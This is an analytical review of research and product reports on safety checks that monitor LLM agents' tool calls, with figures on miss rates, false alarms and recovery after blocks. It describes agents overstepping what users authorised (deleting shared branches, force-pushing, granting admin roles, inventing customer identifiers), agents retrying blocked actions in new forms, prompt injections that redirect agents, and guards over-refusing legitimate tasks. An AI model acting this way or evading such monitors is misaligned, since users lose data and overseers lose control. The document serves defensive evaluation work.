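A check's score can depend as much on the benchmark as on the underlying model. DeAction, a check built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 84 percent accurate on the benchmark its developers published with it. With the same model, it scored 58 percent on OSGuard and correctly labelled only 21 percent of the unsafe actions. Part of the drop may come from OSGuard having three labels, while the earlier benchmark has only two, aligned and misaligned.

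### Whether the alarm comes in time

A check can correctly identify an unsafe trajectory but do so too late. Suppose an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and then creates a public link to it. Creating the link is the first hazardous step. An alarm at that step is in time, because the check runs before the tool does, but an alarm one step later comes after the link has been created.

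*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test, in which the alarm must come before the first hazardous step. The system keeps a compact numerical summary of the trajectory and updates it at each step. It uses this summary to compute one score for the danger of the proposed action and another for accumulated risk. It intervenes if either the first score or a combination of the two passes a threshold. Each call took about 25 milliseconds on average, while checks that prompt a large model took several seconds in the same tests.

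On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of risks that build up gradually, DreamGuard raised an early alarm in 96.3 percent of unsafe trajectories and a false alarm in 3.7 percent of safe ones. It had been trained on other trajectories from the same benchmark. The published detection and false alarm rates for SafetyDrift are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test included only about 27 unsafe and 27 safe trajectories. At that size, a single error would change a rate by almost four percentage points.

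On ASSE-Security, where most hazards are immediate, DreamGuard's early alarm rate was 34.8 percent. It raised an alarm at some point in 77.2 percent of the unsafe trajectories, but that figure includes alarms raised after the damage. The share it could have stopped in time is therefore between these two figures. The labels marking the first hazardous step are also uncertain. Lin and colleagues had GPT-5.1 propose the step and two people review it, and the reviewers chose exactly the same step in only 79.6 percent of cases on this benchmark.

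A check can also score well on earliness by raising alarms constantly. When Lin and colleagues removed the running summary, early alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 34.8 to 61.7 percent, but false alarms rose from 9.8 to 73.7 percent of safe trajectories. Even a correct early alarm has a drawback, because it stops an action that is harmless in itself.

### Exact checks on shell commands

Some properties of an action need no judgement. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a conventional program that decides whether a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, is valid. It makes three checks:

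1. Syntax. The shell's own parser reads the command without running it.
2. Program name. The named program must exist on the computer.
3. Options. Each option, such as `-r`, must appear in a list that the checker extracts from the program's help pages.

The test used 9,930 commands for 482 tools. The 1,986 valid commands came from a public collection of human-written examples. Althoubi made the invalid ones by altering commands, with 1,986 in each of four groups: bad syntax, missing programs, invalid long options and invalid short options.

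The three checks together caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands, with a false positive rate of 10.0 percent. The syntax and program-name checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false positives. All 198 false positives came from real options that the checker had failed to extract from the help pages. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command that fails the syntax or program-name check, but only warning about a doubtful option. A check takes about 2.6 milliseconds once the options are stored.

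The scores depend heavily on how the test was put together. The exact checks caught half of the errors because two of the four equal groups contained the kinds of errors they detect. The checks use the same parser and name lookup that confirmed the labels, so perfect scores on those two groups were guaranteed. Skipping one ambiguous type of option cut the false positive rate to 7.0 percent without reducing recall, but recall could not have fallen because the test contained no invalid options of that type. Althoubi also tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all were valid, so the test provides little evidence about the errors that current agents make.

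The test measures whether a command is valid, not whether it is safe. A correctly typed command that deletes a company's backups passes all three checks, while a harmless command with a misspelt option fails. Althoubi states this limit and leaves harmful but valid commands to other safeguards.

The same work shows that the form of an action can determine whether a check is possible. A coding agent can describe an edit by line number or by quoting the text to replace. When the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number silently changed the wrong lines in 99.1 percent of cases. Edits that quoted the exact text never did, because the program rejected them if the text didn't match. An operator can sometimes get a more reliable check by changing the tool's arguments instead of the checker.

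### How false alarms add up over a task

The chance of a wrongful block grows with each action, as the earlier example with a 2 percent rate showed. For a false positive rate f and n harmless actions, with independent errors, it is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a check wrongly flags 7 percent of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 77 percent of harmless 20-action tasks (1 − 0.93²⁰). To interrupt no more than a tenth of them, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.5 percent per action.

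At similar false positive rates, a plan check interrupts fewer harmless tasks than an action check because it runs once per plan rather than once per step. With a false positive rate of 6.7 percent, Safiron would interrupt about one harmless task in fifteen if the agent never had to write a new plan. An action check with almost the same rate would interrupt three out of four harmless 20-step tasks.

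Real errors are rarely independent. Althoubi's false positives involved only 95 of the 482 tools, so an agent that keeps using one of those tools may keep setting off the same alarm, while agents that use other tools may never do so. If all the false alarms fell in the same 7 percent of tasks, the check would interrupt only those tasks. The average rate would then match almost no operator's experience, so each operator needs a separate rate for its own tools.

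Lin and colleagues avoid the calculation by setting DreamGuard's thresholds for whole tasks. They take the highest step score from each of n safe trajectories and sort these scores in ascending order. The threshold is the kth value, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, α is the share of safe tasks they are willing to interrupt, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 safe trajectories and an α of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th value. This works only if new tasks resemble those used to set the threshold. With thresholds set on SafetyDrift, DreamGuard raised false alarms in 29.4 percent of safe AgentDojo trajectories.

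### When a second check helps

Developers often stack checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of unsafe actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action only 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always miss the same actions, the second check adds nothing and the combined miss rate stays at 10 percent. For two checks with the same miss rate m, the general formula is:

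P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checks' misses, where 0 means uncorrelated and 1 means identical. If m is 10 percent and ρ is 0.5, the pair misses 5.5 percent of unsafe actions, more than five times the 1 percent that independent checks would miss.

Two independent checks raise more false alarms than two identical ones. If either check can block an action and each wrongly blocks 7 percent of harmless actions, independent checks together block 13.5 percent of them, while identical checks still block 7 percent. Adding a second model similar to the first may therefore add little protection and few false alarms, while adding a very different one can improve protection but will usually block more legitimate work.

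Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead agents are also hard for checks to recognise, which is a reason to expect an agent and its checker to miss some of the same hazards. Their evidence is suggestive, since Gemini wrongly labelled half of the actions that Claude Sonnet 4.5, another company's model, produced in the runs with added hazards. Using a different model as the checker, as Del Rosario and colleagues advise, may reduce these shared misses without eliminating them.

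A model and a conventional program make different kinds of mistakes, but combining them helps against a particular danger only if both can detect it. Althoubi's checker misses every valid command that deletes the wrong folder, so adding it to an LLM judge does not reduce that risk. A rule that limits deletion to certain folders could catch the command even when the judge wrongly approved it.

Labelled sets are well suited to measuring how often two checks miss the same unsafe actions. Suppose two checks are run on the same 500 unsafe actions and each misses 50. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 5 of the same actions. If both miss 30, the second check adds much less protection than its 90% recall suggests.

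### Rare risks and agents that try again

Test sets contain far more unsafe items than most operators will encounter.

| Test | Items | Share that the check should block |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron's plans | 1,672 | 40% |
| StepGuard's human-checked trajectories | 100 | 50% |
| OSGuard's actions | 324 | 75% |
| Althoubi's shell commands | 9,930 | 80% |

Researchers choose these shares to get enough examples of each kind, so they are not estimates of how often agents misbehave. The share of risky plans strongly affects how likely a flagged plan is to be risky. About nine in ten of the plans that Safiron flagged on its benchmark were risky. If only one plan in a thousand were risky, as in the earlier example of moderation checks, that figure would fall to about one in seventy. Companies that run agents at scale, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, can build test sets from their own traffic, but someone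 still has to find and label the rare unsafe actions.

A fixed set of labelled examples also can't show how an agent responds to a verdict. After a block, the agent might choose a safe alternative, give up on a legitimate task, or rephrase the same unsafe action until it passes. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used Gemini, their best check on labelled actions, to check a running agent's actions on 45 tasks with added hazards. The number of tasks the agent completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15.

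## Experiments with the agent running inside the wrapper

In a live experiment, the agent runs inside the wrapper with tools that change a simulated database or computer, so researchers can observe how it responds when the wrapper blocks an action. The agent may retry, give up, or satisfy one rule by breaking another, for example by inventing personal details to pass an identity check.

Adding a guard sometimes changes the results very little. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran an agent on 45 hazardous tasks, and it completed 28 safely with the guard and 28 without it. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run after several retries, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it.

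*AgentGuard* (2026) describes 15 guardrails for coding agents, learned from earlier faulty runs. Useful work was lost in 55 of 300 test runs. According to the paper, this suggests that agents abandon feasible work too early after a guardrail fires.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against simulated customers who try to manipulate them. Once the agent has resisted the forbidden request, the customer asks for a permitted alternative, if there is one. The run counts as a failure if the agent refuses that too, because a score that counted only forbidden actions would reward an agent for giving up.

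### Safe and unsafe success

Three rates separate these outcomes. For run i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the task ends in the correct final state and 0 otherwise. Let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule along the way and 0 otherwise. Over n runs:

- Success rate: SR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ
- Safe success rate: SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)
- Unsafe success rate: USR = SR − SSR

Suppose an agent without a wrapper attempts 100 bookings (invented figures). It completes 40, but breaks a rule in 25 of those. SR is 40 percent, SSR is 15 percent and USR is 25 percent.

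With a wrapper that blocks every violation, the agent might find a permitted way to complete 5 of the 25 tasks and give up on the other 20. SR would then fall to 20 percent, SSR would rise to 20 percent and USR would fall to zero. If the agent gave up on all 25, the wrapper would still prevent violations in those tasks, but SSR would stay at 15 percent.

### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 50 airline and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The experiments used GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model attempted each task three times in each of three architectures, for a total of 2,970 runs.

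1. Tool-Calling has no wrapper. The model's tool calls run immediately.
2. Triad divides the work between a planner, which chooses the next step, an actor, which writes the tool call or reply, and a verifier, which approves or rejects it using general rules.
3. Triad-Safety works the same way, but the verifier's prompt also contains the company's procedural rules.

One model plays all three roles. After a rejection, the actor receives the verifier's criticism and tries again. After three rejections in one turn, the system runs the last proposal anyway.

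An auditing program then searched the logs for three kinds of violation: changing a record before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without explicit consent, and using invented data or identifiers. The table compares the results for Tool-Calling and Triad-Safety as percentages. The last column gives the success rate of runs in which the verifier intervened, counting both safe and unsafe successes.

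| Model and tasks | Success, no wrapper | Safe success, no wrapper | Success, Triad-Safety | Safe success, Triad-Safety | Success after a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 | 17.4 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 | 23.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Safe success exceeded 5 percent in only one setting, when GLM-4-9B reached 5.3 percent on airline tasks with the general verifier. Giving the verifier the company's rules brought no clear improvement.

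The wrapped agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The average airline run with GPT-OSS-20B rose from about 32,500 tokens to 90,100. Sah and colleagues call this increase the verifier tax, but it also includes the planner's tokens, and no version of the experiment used the verifier without the planner.

### What the verifier caught and missed

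The study reports that verifiers intercepted up to 94 percent of violations. The abstract calls this a share of non-compliant actions, but the introduction and conclusion call it a share of episodes. It must be a share of actions, because the verifier intervened in at most 71 percent of runs (246 of 345) in any setting. The results section also defines it as the chance that the verifier stops a non-compliant proposal, which was 94.1 percent for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks.

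Even if the figure is a share of actions, it can't be based on the same count of violations as the safe success rate. The audit found invented data in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. Even if every run without a wrapper contained invented data, at least 90 percent of the wrapped runs, or more than 600, did too. If these were only the 5.9 percent of violations that the verifier missed, it would have had to block about 10,000 others, but it issued only about 2,500 rejections in the whole study.

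A possible explanation is that the verifier's prompt requires it to approve any tool that searches for a customer, because the agent needs such tools to establish identity. In one run without a wrapper, a customer was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, gained access to an account and completed the task. A verifier that followed its prompt would have approved that search.

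The audit may also have been too strict. It counts identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state" as violations. Read literally, that definition includes an order number the customer typed. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. The program would need an exception for details the customer supplies.

### Recovery after a block

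Sah and colleagues report that recovery after a block ranged from 21 percent in simpler tasks to near zero in complex retail tasks. They define recovery as any success, even an unsafe one, after an intervention. The two ends of the range seem to come from different columns of their results. The column that gives about 21 percent for airline tasks gives between 6 and 17 percent for retail tasks. The near-zero figure for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks comes from only three cases.

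These rates are less alarming when compared with the agents' overall success rates. With Triad-Safety, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 23.3 percent of all airline runs and 20.9 percent of those with a block. Across all wrapped runs, the success rate was 21.3 percent with neither a rejection nor a tool error, 18.7 percent after a rejection alone, and 7.7 percent after both. A block by itself therefore seems to have reduced these agents' success only slightly, since they failed most tasks anyway. Harder tasks may also lead to more rejections, so the block may not have caused even this small gap.

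In one successful recovery, a customer claimed to have booked a flight ten hours earlier and demanded a refund. The reservation was older than 24 hours and had no insurance, so the verifier stopped the refund. The agent explained the policy, held to it when the customer argued, and transferred the case to a human. This counted as a success because the correct outcome was to leave the booking unchanged.

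Letting the last proposal through after three rejections is unsafe in principle, but it hardly affected the results because only 28 of the 1,980 wrapped runs reached the limit, and one of those succeeded. The verifier gave the same reason for all three rejections in these runs, so more retries would probably not have helped. A deployed wrapper should still fail closed after the third rejection, since it would otherwise run calls that its own check had rejected.

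The study's main weakness is that both models failed most of the tasks even without a wrapper, and each judged its own proposals. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover differently. In He and colleagues' tests of Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 88 percent safe success on 50 airline tasks, but under a different set of rules.

Success rates also vary a lot between experiments. In a separate test of longer conversations, GPT-OSS-20B completed 3.2 percent of retail tasks with a limit of 15 turns, compared with about 21 percent in the main experiment. Sah and colleagues warn against comparing the two because the simulated customer behaves randomly. If randomness can cause a gap that large, a difference of a few points between architectures is weak evidence that one is better.

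### Naming the broken rule

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback after a blocked call helps an agent more than a bare refusal. Its wrapper checks every call against rules written in Lean. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted 278 customer-service tasks under three conditions. The first had no wrapper. In the second, the wrapper reported only that a blocked call had not run. In the third, it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

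| Outcome | No wrapper | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | n/a | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | n/a | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

When denials came with feedback, agents repeated fewer blocked calls and more often met the missing requirement. The evidence that they completed more tasks is weaker. Bare denials caused a statistically significant drop in task completion compared with no wrapper, and denials with feedback did not, but the difference between the two kinds of denial was not significant.

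Agents later carried out 5.5 percent of denied actions properly after bare denials and 9.1 percent after denials with feedback. These rates aren't directly comparable to the higher recovery rates in *The Verifier Tax* because they measure something different. Sankar and colleagues count a recovery only when the agent meets the missing requirement and then carries out the denied action. Many denied actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, should never run.

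Model size alone can't explain the poor results in *The Verifier Tax*. Qwen3.5-9B, about the same size as GLM-4-9B, completed 84.9 percent of its tasks without a wrapper. The Qwen agents also made fewer errors for the wrapper to correct. In 1,390 runs without one, Sankar and colleagues found at least 33 calls that broke a formal rule and changed a record. With the wrapper, no call that broke a formal rule ran. An LLM judge that applied the full written policy still flagged 6.5 percent of runs with wrapper feedback, down from 9.7 percent without a wrapper. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, and others involved requirements missing from the formal rules.

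Feedback can't help when the policy blocks every way to reach the goal. On a second benchmark, agents could read records but not change them. Completion of benign tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, even though every denial came with feedback. In telecom, where benign tasks rarely needed to change anything, completion stayed at about 75 percent.

A wrapper could also propose the correction itself. Sankar and colleagues took the 252 denials caused by a wrong argument and had Lean search for a small change that the rules would allow. It found one for 88 of the denials, typically within 2 milliseconds, and proved that the policy permitted the new call. Most repairs changed a refund's destination to the original payment method. The search ran after the experiment, so no agent received a repair. The proof covers only the written rules and the researchers' definition of an acceptable edit, so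 an operator would still have to consider whether the customer wants the repaired call.

### Revising a plan instead of refusing the task

A guard that can only allow or block has no good answer when an acceptable task contains one bad instruction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, give the example of a request to test an aircraft design in a wind tunnel, followed by text telling the agent to ignore the task and use an attacker's tool. Their guard model, Tri-Guard, chooses one of three verdicts before each tool call:

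1. Proceed. The call runs.
2. Refuse. The agent explains that it can't help, and the task ends.
3. Update. The guard explains what is wrong with the plan, the agent revises it, and the guard checks the new version.

If the guard has not approved a plan after three attempts, the task ends and the call does not run. The framework is called TRIAD but is unrelated to the architecture that Sah and colleagues tested.

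Sun and colleagues built Tri-Guard by training Qwen3.5-9B on trajectories that GPT-5.4 had annotated with explanations and verdicts. They tested it with four agent models on 51 benign tasks, each combined with 40 attacker instructions. On average, attacks succeeded in 74.45 percent of cases without a guard and 10.42 percent with Tri-Guard. By steering agents away from the attacker's instructions, Tri-Guard also raised the completion rate for the original tasks from 28.45 to 68.60 percent.

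They also tested different guards in the same loop with the same agent, Qwen3-32B. The table shows the results, in percent, for attacks in which the attacker's instructions arrived in a tool's output.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Safiron | 61.1 | 8.1 | 30.8 |
| TS-Guard | 4.2 | 0.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without the training | 4.8 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
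| Tri-Guard | 6.1 | 61.6 | 13.9 |

TS-Guard, an earlier model that rates the risk of each tool call, stopped slightly more attacks than Tri-Guard, but the agent completed almost no useful work. Tri-Guard's base model gave similar results before training. Training it to ask for a revision let the agent complete more useful work but also let a few more attacks through. Scores on labelled plans can be poor predictors of live performance. Safiron caught 97.3 percent of the risky plans in its developers' benchmark, but most attacks still succeeded when it ran in this loop.

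These tasks suit feedback unusually well because a safe version always exists. The agent only has to ignore the planted text and finish the original task. By contrast, when a customer wants a forbidden refund, no revision of the plan can deliver it.

Revision also has drawbacks. On a separate set of benign requests, Qwen3-32B refused 17 percent with Tri-Guard and 1 percent without it. The average time per step rose from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds, although most updates needed only one revision.

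### Correcting mistakes before they run

The same approach can fix ordinary errors. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 scenarios in fields such as email, finance and customer service. Three guardrails check each proposed tool call at the same time. One looks for invalid or missing arguments, another for required tools the agent has skipped, and the third for redundant or irrelevant calls.

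The guard passes the call, returns corrective feedback or blocks the call. After feedback, the agent can try again, but after two unsuccessful retries the guard permanently blocks the call and alerts a person. The checks are described as rule-based in the design, but all three used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiments.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 scenarios without the guard. With the guard, it passed 30 of those (19.9 percent) and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed before (0.5 percent). Chance would produce about as many new failures as new passes, so this looks like a real improvement. The guard also raised the scores of all six models tested, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Adding safety instructions to the prompt barely helped the strongest models, but it raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points.

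These results provide little evidence on whether feedback makes rule-breaking agents safer, because most of the recorded failures were task errors, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios and their expected tool calls, and it judged the agents' answers. When it also served as the guard, it may have steered agents towards calls it would later mark as correct. People reviewed every scenario, and the judge agreed with human annotators in 56 of 60 sampled cases, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

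### Ending the task at the first block

A wrapper can also give the agent only one attempt. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested such a guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, while studying skills, which are written instructions that agents reuse across tasks. Harmless skills made five models better at benign tasks but also more likely to act on harmful requests. For instance, an agent with a skill for using appliances put a phone in a microwave and switched it on despite recognising the risk.

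The guard is an LLM judge that reads the request, up to 20 earlier steps and the proposed call. It returns "allow" or "block", and a block ends the task. Invalid replies, errors and timeouts also count as blocks. The unsafe action rate is the share of harmful requests on which the agent carried out at least one unsafe action. The table gives the results, in percent, for Qwen3-30B with skills.

| Tasks | Unsafe action rate, no guard | Unsafe action rate, guard | Benign tasks, no guard | Benign tasks, guard |
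|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (SafeAgentBench) | 86.7 | 44.0 | 70.3 | 67.6 |
| Online tools (AgentHarm) | 30.7 | 6.9 | 79.0 | 71.9 |
| Computer use (LPS-Bench) | 66.2 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 52.3 |

The unsafe action rate fell by 42.7, 23.8 and 46.2 percentage points, while accuracy on benign tasks fell by 2.7, 7.1 and 7.7 points. The 2.7-point loss, on household tasks, is the least certain because the test may have been small. This model's household accuracy figures without skills, with skills, and with both skills and the guard all fit a test of 37 or 74 tasks, which would mean that it completed only one or two fewer tasks with the guard. On the 65 computer-use tasks, the number completed fell from 39 to 34.

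The first block ended the task, so the agent could not try another route. Every remaining unsafe action was one the guard had allowed, which makes the experiment an unusually direct test of the guard's false negatives. The guard had many false negatives on household tasks.

Ending the task can also prevent the final harm without preventing every unsafe step. On computer-use tasks, the guard cut the rate at which the agent completed the harmful goal from 55.4 to 3.1 percent. The agent still took an unsafe action on 20 percent of harmful requests, and sometimes that action alone may do all the damage an attacker needs.

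### Design choices behind the different results

Feedback alone doesn't explain why some wrappers helped more than others. The verifier in *The Verifier Tax* also gave its agent reasons for rejecting a proposal, but safe success stayed close to zero. When Sankar and colleagues varied only the feedback, the share of tasks completed changed by about two percentage points.

How readily the guard requests a revision seems to matter more. Sun and colleagues raised task completion from 0.6 to 61.6 percent by replacing TS-Guard with Tri-Guard, with the agent and the loop unchanged. Revision works only when the task has a safe version that the policy allows.

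The agent also has to be able to complete the task. The models in *The Verifier Tax* succeeded about as often after a block as overall, which suggests that general weakness limited them more than the wrapper did. A wrapper can help by supplying the next permitted step, as Soteria does with its verified plan. All these experiments used simulated tasks, so the recovery rates for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in the next section are an important comparison.

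None of these studies compared stopping with retrying using the same guard, agent and tasks. Stopping prevents a hijacked agent from trying again, but it also means that every false alarm ends a legitimate task. Tri-Guard ends the task when the request itself is harmful and returns the plan for revision when only part of it is harmful, which seems a sensible default. When an action can't be undone, an operator may still prefer to stop at the first block.

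## Results from deployed products

Simulated tasks can't show how well a wrapper works for real users doing ordinary work. Since the spring of 2026, two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have let a language model make many of the approval decisions that users used to make. Both companies have published results. Outside researchers have also tested both products on deliberately ambiguous requests and found far worse results. Google offers a similar check for any kind of business agent.

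### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, hands most of these decisions to an LLM judge called the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an action can take one of three routes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without review. So do actions that match the user's own narrow permission rules, for example a rule that allows code formatters. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command.
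2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because developers can inspect them later in version control, the system that records changes to the code.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the launch of other agents.

The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and works in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions that pass run immediately. If an action is flagged, the second stage processes the same material and writes out its reasoning before giving a decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage is rarely needed.

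The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's words or tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's words so that the agent can't argue for its own action, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved it. It removes tool results because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic's engineers left both in, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, meaning steps that serve the user's goal but go beyond what the user authorised. When they removed the user's messages as well, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

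Hiding tool results from the classifier removes evidence it needs to check some actions. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or invented it.

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In auto mode, the deletion would go to the classifier because it is a shell command. The first stage should flag it as destructive, and the second should then check whether the user's words cover this deletion. The classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says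 otherwise, so it should block the command.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent continues the task. It receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer path and not work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

The classifier also checks any task that one agent hands to another. Without this step, the second agent's classifier would treat the first agent's instruction as a user's request and the work as authorised.

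### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first row of the table gives the false positive rate, and the other two rows give false negative rates.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

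The second stage clears most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged.

Anthropic calls the 17 percent miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real mistakes by agents that were trying to help. The estimate is imprecise, since nine misses in 52 cases give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent.

The true rate could be higher for reasons the interval does not account for. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used this set to decide what the classifier reads and how cautious the first stage is, so the design is partly fitted to these cases.

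In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good. The classifier therefore sometimes fails at the kind of judgement needed in the branch example.

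### What the rates mean for 10,000 calls

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 calls are dangerous. This rate is invented, but Anthropic's false positive and false negative rates then give these approximate results:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless calls | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |

Only about one in six blocked calls is dangerous, even though the classifier blocks a very small share of harmless calls. Across the confidence interval, between one and three of the 10 dangerous calls would get through.

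The first stage alone would catch about nine of the 10 dangerous calls, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would allow roughly 810 of those harmless calls, along with one more dangerous call. The second stage is well worth adding if that dangerous call only deletes a temporary file, but not if it deletes a company's customer database.

As with any action check, false alarms add up over a long session, so Anthropic lets the agent continue after a block. This also lets the agent retry a dangerous action in another form.

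Figures from customers are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software company Gusto reports that about 10 percent of its sessions include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, wrongful blocks alone would produce that share if a typical session contained about 26 harmless calls. The figure therefore provides little evidence of how many blocks were justified.

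### Changes to auto mode since March

Auto mode began as a research preview for team accounts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's health-privacy configuration. The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

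Several of the changes reduce how much the classifier must infer about consent. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is now a "hard deny", which the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. To do it, a user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic also lets operators name the repositories, internet domains and cloud storage that the classifier should trust.

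Other changes give the classifier facts about the environment. It now receives information on whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. It also receives the current state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. These additions partly relax the original design, in which the classifier relied on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

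Auto mode also fails closed. If the server that reviews actions returns no verdict on one, Claude Code denies it.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In another, it tried to kill processes on about two thousand running software units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. These examples show that the classifier has prevented serious mistakes, but Anthropic chose which successes to publish, so we can't calculate a catch rate from them. The next section covers a study with 1,053 testers that provides a rate for the updated product.

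### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies first on a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. An action outside these limits needs approval. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. The second agent doesn't review actions that stay inside the sandbox.

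Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, then continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted users 720 times. With Auto-review, it did so three times.

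These figures don't show how many of the verdicts were wrong. Some of the 713 approvals may have been dangerous, and some of the seven denials may have been mistaken. The closest figure to a false positive rate comes from a sample of sandbox-crossing actions that users had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1 percent of them. Some of the other 0.9 percent may have been correct denials, since users sometimes approve things carelessly. Anthropic's 0.4 percent is a share of tool calls in general, whereas OpenAI's 0.9 percent is a share only of actions that leave the sandbox, so comparing them doesn't show which product blocks less legitimate work.

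Auto-review missed 9.7 percent of synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. Anthropic's auto mode missed 17 percent, but its 52 test cases were real. Its miss rate on those cases was three times its miss rate on synthetic leaks, which suggests that synthetic cases may be easier.

In OpenAI's internal use, Codex went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. In Sankar and colleagues' simulated customer-service tasks, agents later carried out only 9.1 percent of denied actions properly, even with feedback. The measures differ, because OpenAI counts any acceptable route to the goal, and programming tasks often have several. OpenAI's result still suggests that a capable agent can complete a task after a block if it has other options.

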